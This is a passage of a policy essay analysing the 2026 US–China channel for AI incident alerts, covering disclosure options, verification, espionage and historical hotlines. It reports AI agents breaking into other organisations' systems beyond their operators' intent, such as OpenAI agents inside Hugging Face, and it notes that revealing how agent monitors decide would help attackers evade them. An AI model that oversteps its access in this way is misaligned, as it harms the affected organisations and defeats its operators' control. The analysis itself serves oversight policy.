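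In early September, Reuters reported an American idea that laboratories in both countries should police themselves and share warnings. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a narrower formal proposal to Vice Premier He Lifeng, suggesting that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a way to communicate rather than a treaty. Xinhua's account of the talks listed AI among the topics but did not address the proposal.

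The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on an "incident line". He now wanted them to settle which dangers mattered most. His examples, reported in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, were uncontrollable agents and non-state attackers, so neither government would be the culprit.

Both governments confirmed the channel after Xi's visit to Washington later that week. The White House called it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese list of outcomes, published in Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), uses the phrase "AI-related incidents". The difference probably doesn't matter, since both terms currently mean AI. But if American officials later reserved "super intelligence" for the most advanced systems, a break-in by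 an older model would count as an incident only under the Chinese wording.

The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, which Xinhua lists separately from the eight outcomes. It is unclear which communication line an officer would use if a military AI agent behaved in unintended ways.

Bessent described his hopes for the talks on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. China's summary of the September agreement did not list either topic. Bessent also warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences.

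Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account doesn't mention the incident channel. A day later, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what these would be or when they would start.

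Bessent added that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He first described this as a rule for "any" military decision, then as a rule for launching a "major military operation". The second version would leave out most cyber operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would verify compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

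The latest step involves only American companies. Trump administration officials met the six signatories of the White House accord on 3 December. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the White House statement, reports that the companies will set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. By the end of December, they are also due to publish a timetable for technical controls that keep models from accessing other systems "in unexpected ways". These controls could include real-time monitoring of agents, though the quoted passages don't require it.

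### Four degrees of disclosure

If an agent run by an American company broke into the billing system of a Chinese power company, what Beijing received would depend on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | What Washington would reveal | When | What Beijing still could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice after an incident | An American agent entered the billing system, and its operator has stopped it | Hours or days after someone notices | How the agent got in; any incident that Washington doesn't report |
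| Exchange of threat indicators | The agent's network addresses, the password it used and its method | During the attack, if someone has noticed it | The trace and the operator's identity |
| Parallel monitoring, each country watching its own agents | Which companies monitor their agents, and perhaps how well | Before any attack | Individual alarms, unless they also lead to a notice |
| Joint access to live data | The trace, as the agent acts | Immediately | Agents outside the scheme |

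Parallel monitoring, in which each country watches its own agents, is hard to rank by how much it reveals, because that depends on whether the countries must prove that their monitoring works. A promise to monitor reveals less than sharing one attacker's address. Proving this may require a country to show the other side how its monitors make decisions, which would help an attacker avoid them.

The channel agreed in September belongs in the first row, although the published texts only set up a line for sending notices and do not require either government to send them. The reported American idea for laboratories would have combined the second and third rows, and Mundie's proposal could fit the third or the fourth. Neither government has described Trump's "joint guardrails," so they cannot yet be assigned to a row.

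The most important unsettled question is the threshold, because it determines whether officials ever use the line. A natural rule would be to use it only when an agent from one country does serious harm in the other. Hardly any of the known cases from 2026 would clearly meet that threshold. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, and the fleet on Tencent Cloud targeted a Chinese map service. The Indian organisations were in a third country. Some of the break-ins by Anthropic's and Google's models might qualify, but the locations of the affected companies are unknown. If the two governments want practice before a crisis, they would need a lower threshold that includes near misses.

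Staffing is only partly settled. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry places the AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, with Bessent and He in charge. Both have direct access to their leaders, which would help in a crisis. But neither will be checking technical details such as server addresses overnight, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would.

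Putting AI within the trade talks also exposes the channel to trade disputes. In 2014, China suspended a related channel, a joint working group on cyber issues, after the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking.

The United States or China could send a notice asking the other government to switch off a machine, preserve its logs, or delay retaliation for a day while investigators work. The two governments haven't published an agreement on any of these requests.

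### Operations that neither state will report

Both countries break into each other's networks, and both would want their intelligence services left out of any joint monitoring. An agreement between Xi and President Obama in 2015 is a precedent. They agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies, but the agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. Researchers at the security company FireEye then counted fewer Chinese break-ins, though the decline had started a year before the agreement. In 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency accused China of breaking the agreement.

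An exemption would be harder to apply to agents. If Beijing gave Washington a list of the agents to ignore, it would expose its own operations. If each side kept its list secret, the victim could not tell whether an unreported attack was an exempt operation, a broken promise, or an accident that nobody had noticed.

Notices would also become less believable, because a government whose spies are caught could call the operation an accident. Suppose ten agents from one country get into the other's systems in a year, eight by accident and two on a spy agency's orders. If the government reports all ten as accidents, each report has an 80 percent chance of being true, which is what the victim would have assumed without it. Now suppose the government must also hand over each agent's trace, and can produce a convincing forgery for only one of the two operations. A report with a convincing trace then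 has an 89 percent chance of being true. The gain is modest, and the government has to hand over eight genuine traces to achieve it.

Live access would reveal much more. A feed of American traces would contain customers' secrets and whatever the agents discovered about other people's systems. If an agent found an unknown flaw in widely used software, anyone watching the feed could exploit it before the maker fixed it. American officials would have a specific reason to worry, because since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report such flaws to a ministry within two days. Chinese officials would presumably worry that American intelligence would use a Chinese feed in the same way.

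Sharing indicators carries a smaller version of this risk. If Washington sends Beijing an attacker's address during an attack, it also reveals that someone in the United States can detect that attacker. An attacker who works for Beijing can then switch to another address.

### Can either side check?

A country that reports no incidents may have had none, may have missed them, or may be hiding them. Other security agreements can be checked against some independent evidence. Instruments abroad can detect an underground nuclear test, and satellites can detect a missile launch. But an AI agent that uses a valid password to copy a file may leave nothing for outsiders to notice.

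The victims' own monitoring is a partial check on concealment. Suppose agents from one country break into the other's systems 20 times in a year, and the victims have a 30 percent chance of independently noticing each break-in. If the first government conceals ten of them, the chance that the victims notice none of those ten is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 percent. Widespread concealment would therefore probably be discovered. If the government conceals only one, the chance that the victims miss it is 70 percent, and that one may well be the most serious.

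Inspections could close part of that gap, but the US government seems unlikely to accept them. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's published statements on the channel do not offer inspections either.

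### Chips, copying and different fears

Bessent's team kept chip export controls out of the September talks, although Beijing has pressed hard to reopen the issue. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend leaving them out, along with open-source policy and access to American models, so that the talks can focus on technical risks. But neither side can keep export controls out of the wider relationship. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to the state-owned newspaper Global Times (2026). He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization told the paper that the United States needed to deal with the problems it had created.

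Washington also accuses Chinese laboratories of distilling American models, and a live feed of traces from those models would be excellent material for distillation. Chinese officials, in turn, could reasonably suspect that an American demand for data from Chinese providers is a way to look for evidence of copying.

Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, argued on 20 November that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

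American participants in the unofficial talks reportedly find Beijing too confident in the Great Firewall, the system that filters foreign internet traffic into China. TNW argues that the firewall does nothing against a swarm of agents. That is probably too strong, since a filter can block connections to known addresses, but it wouldn't stop an agent running on a machine inside China. Not all Chinese officials are complacent. Shortly before the report, China's cyberspace regulator had warned of "extreme" risks from losing control of AI.

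Chinese commentators also disagree with the Americans about motives. Asia Times (2026) summarises Chinese state media articles claiming that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race. A blog tied to the state broadcaster CCTV called for a "scientific definition" of model safety not imposed by any single country or company. The same concern could arise over the threshold for an incident, because whoever defines an incident decides whose models appear in the notices.

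The academic texts are more positive. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued in Foreign Policy in September that regular dialogue is strategically necessary because the risks of advanced models cross borders. She thinks dialogue cannot end the competition but can help the two countries manage shared risks, gain confidence in each other's technical work and keep the competition from causing a crisis. Fudan University (2026) credits the May summit with putting AI into a more practical framework and considers the long-term prospects promising.

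Da Wei, who directs the same Tsinghua centre, wrote in Foreign Affairs that Beijing now sees itself as an equal and worries less about American efforts to hold it back. TNW infers that China has little reason to give up bargaining power for a monitoring agreement "it never asked for". But Xi himself had called for technological monitoring and early warning that summer. The Chinese texts support talking about AI risks and keeping AI under human control, but none of them offers American officials access to Chinese agents' records.

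### The Washington–Moscow comparison

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) mentions that some people have likened the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The original was a teleprinter link that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1963, after important messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. In 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, during a war in which Moscow backed Israel's opponents. Washington used the link to explain that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. An AI channel has a similar purpose, which is to explain alarming activity before the other side can misread it.

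But the American government knew where its aircraft were and why. It didn't know that OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't know until seven days after Hugging Face had cut them off. A government can warn only about incidents that a company has noticed and reported, so the channel depends on each country's monitoring and reporting rules.

The 1963 agreement also did not specify when to send a message. A second agreement, in 1971, required immediate notice of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China still lack shared criteria of this kind and a common understanding of how to respond. By that comparison, the AI channel resembles the 1963 agreement before the 1971 requirement was added.

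The line for cyber incidents that the United States and Russia set up in 2013 is a closer match. They ran it through centres that already handled nuclear notices around the clock, and arranged for their technical teams to exchange indicators, so it covered the first two rows of the table. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interfering in the American election. In 2017 NotPetya, a destructive program that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Russia denied responsibility, and there is no public sign that it warned anyone. States can use such a line to complain about each other's operations, but a state that denies an operation won't use it to report that the operation has got out of hand.

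China's record with crisis hotlines is also discouraging. When an American reconnaissance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, the US ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. In 2023 China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

### Lessons from disease reporting

The AI channel lacks the contact and reporting rules found in the International Health Regulations. Under those regulations, each country must keep a contact point that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any time. A country must also notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak if at least two of these conditions are met: its effects are serious, it is unusual, it might spread abroad, or other countries might restrict travel or trade.

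Governments could adapt the test to agents with four questions of their own:

1. Did the agent do serious harm?
2. Did it do something that its operator had not intended?
3. Did it reach a system in the other country?
4. Could the other government mistake it for a state attack?

The break-in at the Chinese power company gets three yes answers, even if the agent only read some bills. If the Tencent fleet had asked an American map service about zoo gates, that request would get two, for the second and third questions. Requiring three yes answers for a notice would therefore leave out trivial cases that a threshold of two would include. The invented questions need testing on many more cases, but officials could do that with public incidents, without exchanging secrets.

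The WHO's reporting rules are a weaker model for enforcement. In December 2019 the WHO learned of the first COVID-19 cluster from a notice on a Wuhan health authority's website. It asked China for confirmation on 1 January and received information on 3 January, although the rules allow 24 hours for a first reply. China suffered no formal penalty. A government that expects blame or trade losses has a reason to delay reporting, as does one that expects lawsuits against an AI company in its country.

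The WHO could at least ask, because the regulations let it act on reports from other sources. The United States and China have no third party that can do this for AI. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, which makes an AI equivalent even less likely. Independent researchers might investigate some incidents, as the Swarmchasers did when they traced the Tencent fleet, but no one is obliged to answer their questions.

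### Is a narrow channel worth having?

If the agents on Tencent Cloud had been trying passwords at an American power company while labelling their work "claude", American investigators would have had a Chinese network address and a misleading label. Through the channel, Washington could have asked Beijing to have the machines switched off, and Beijing could have asked Tencent what the machines were doing. In the real case, the agents kept working for four days after outsiders had named Tencent Cloud, so even an answer on the second day would have been useful. Neither government would have had to reveal how its spies work.

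The best reason to have the channel is that it can help when an accident looks like an attack and both governments want it to stop. It requires little of either government, and several sceptics of a larger agreement think something this small is possible. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security thinks the two countries could exchange information about incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he expects distrust to slow even that.

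A critic can answer that the channel won't help with the gravest attacks, because they are likely to be deliberate and the state behind them won't announce them. Notices will also come too late to prevent most accidents, since agents can take over servers within hours, as they did at Hugging Face. Both leaders can point to the channel as proof that they have dealt with the problem, which may reduce the pressure on them to require monitoring at home. A false claim of an accident could also give an attacker another day.

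Most of this shows that the channel can't replace monitoring. A notice could falsely reassure the government that receives it, but the two governments can avoid this if neither treats a notice as proof. Silence is a more serious risk, because a government that asks about an attack and gets no reply may conclude that the other side ordered it, which could make the crisis worse than if there were no channel.

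The seventh premise therefore holds for states only in its weakest form. They have agreed to keep a channel for warning each other, but not to share what their monitors detect. They could make the channel more dependable without revealing anything more by naming duty officers and sending test messages. Operators in Washington and Moscow tested their hotline every hour so that each side knew someone was there.
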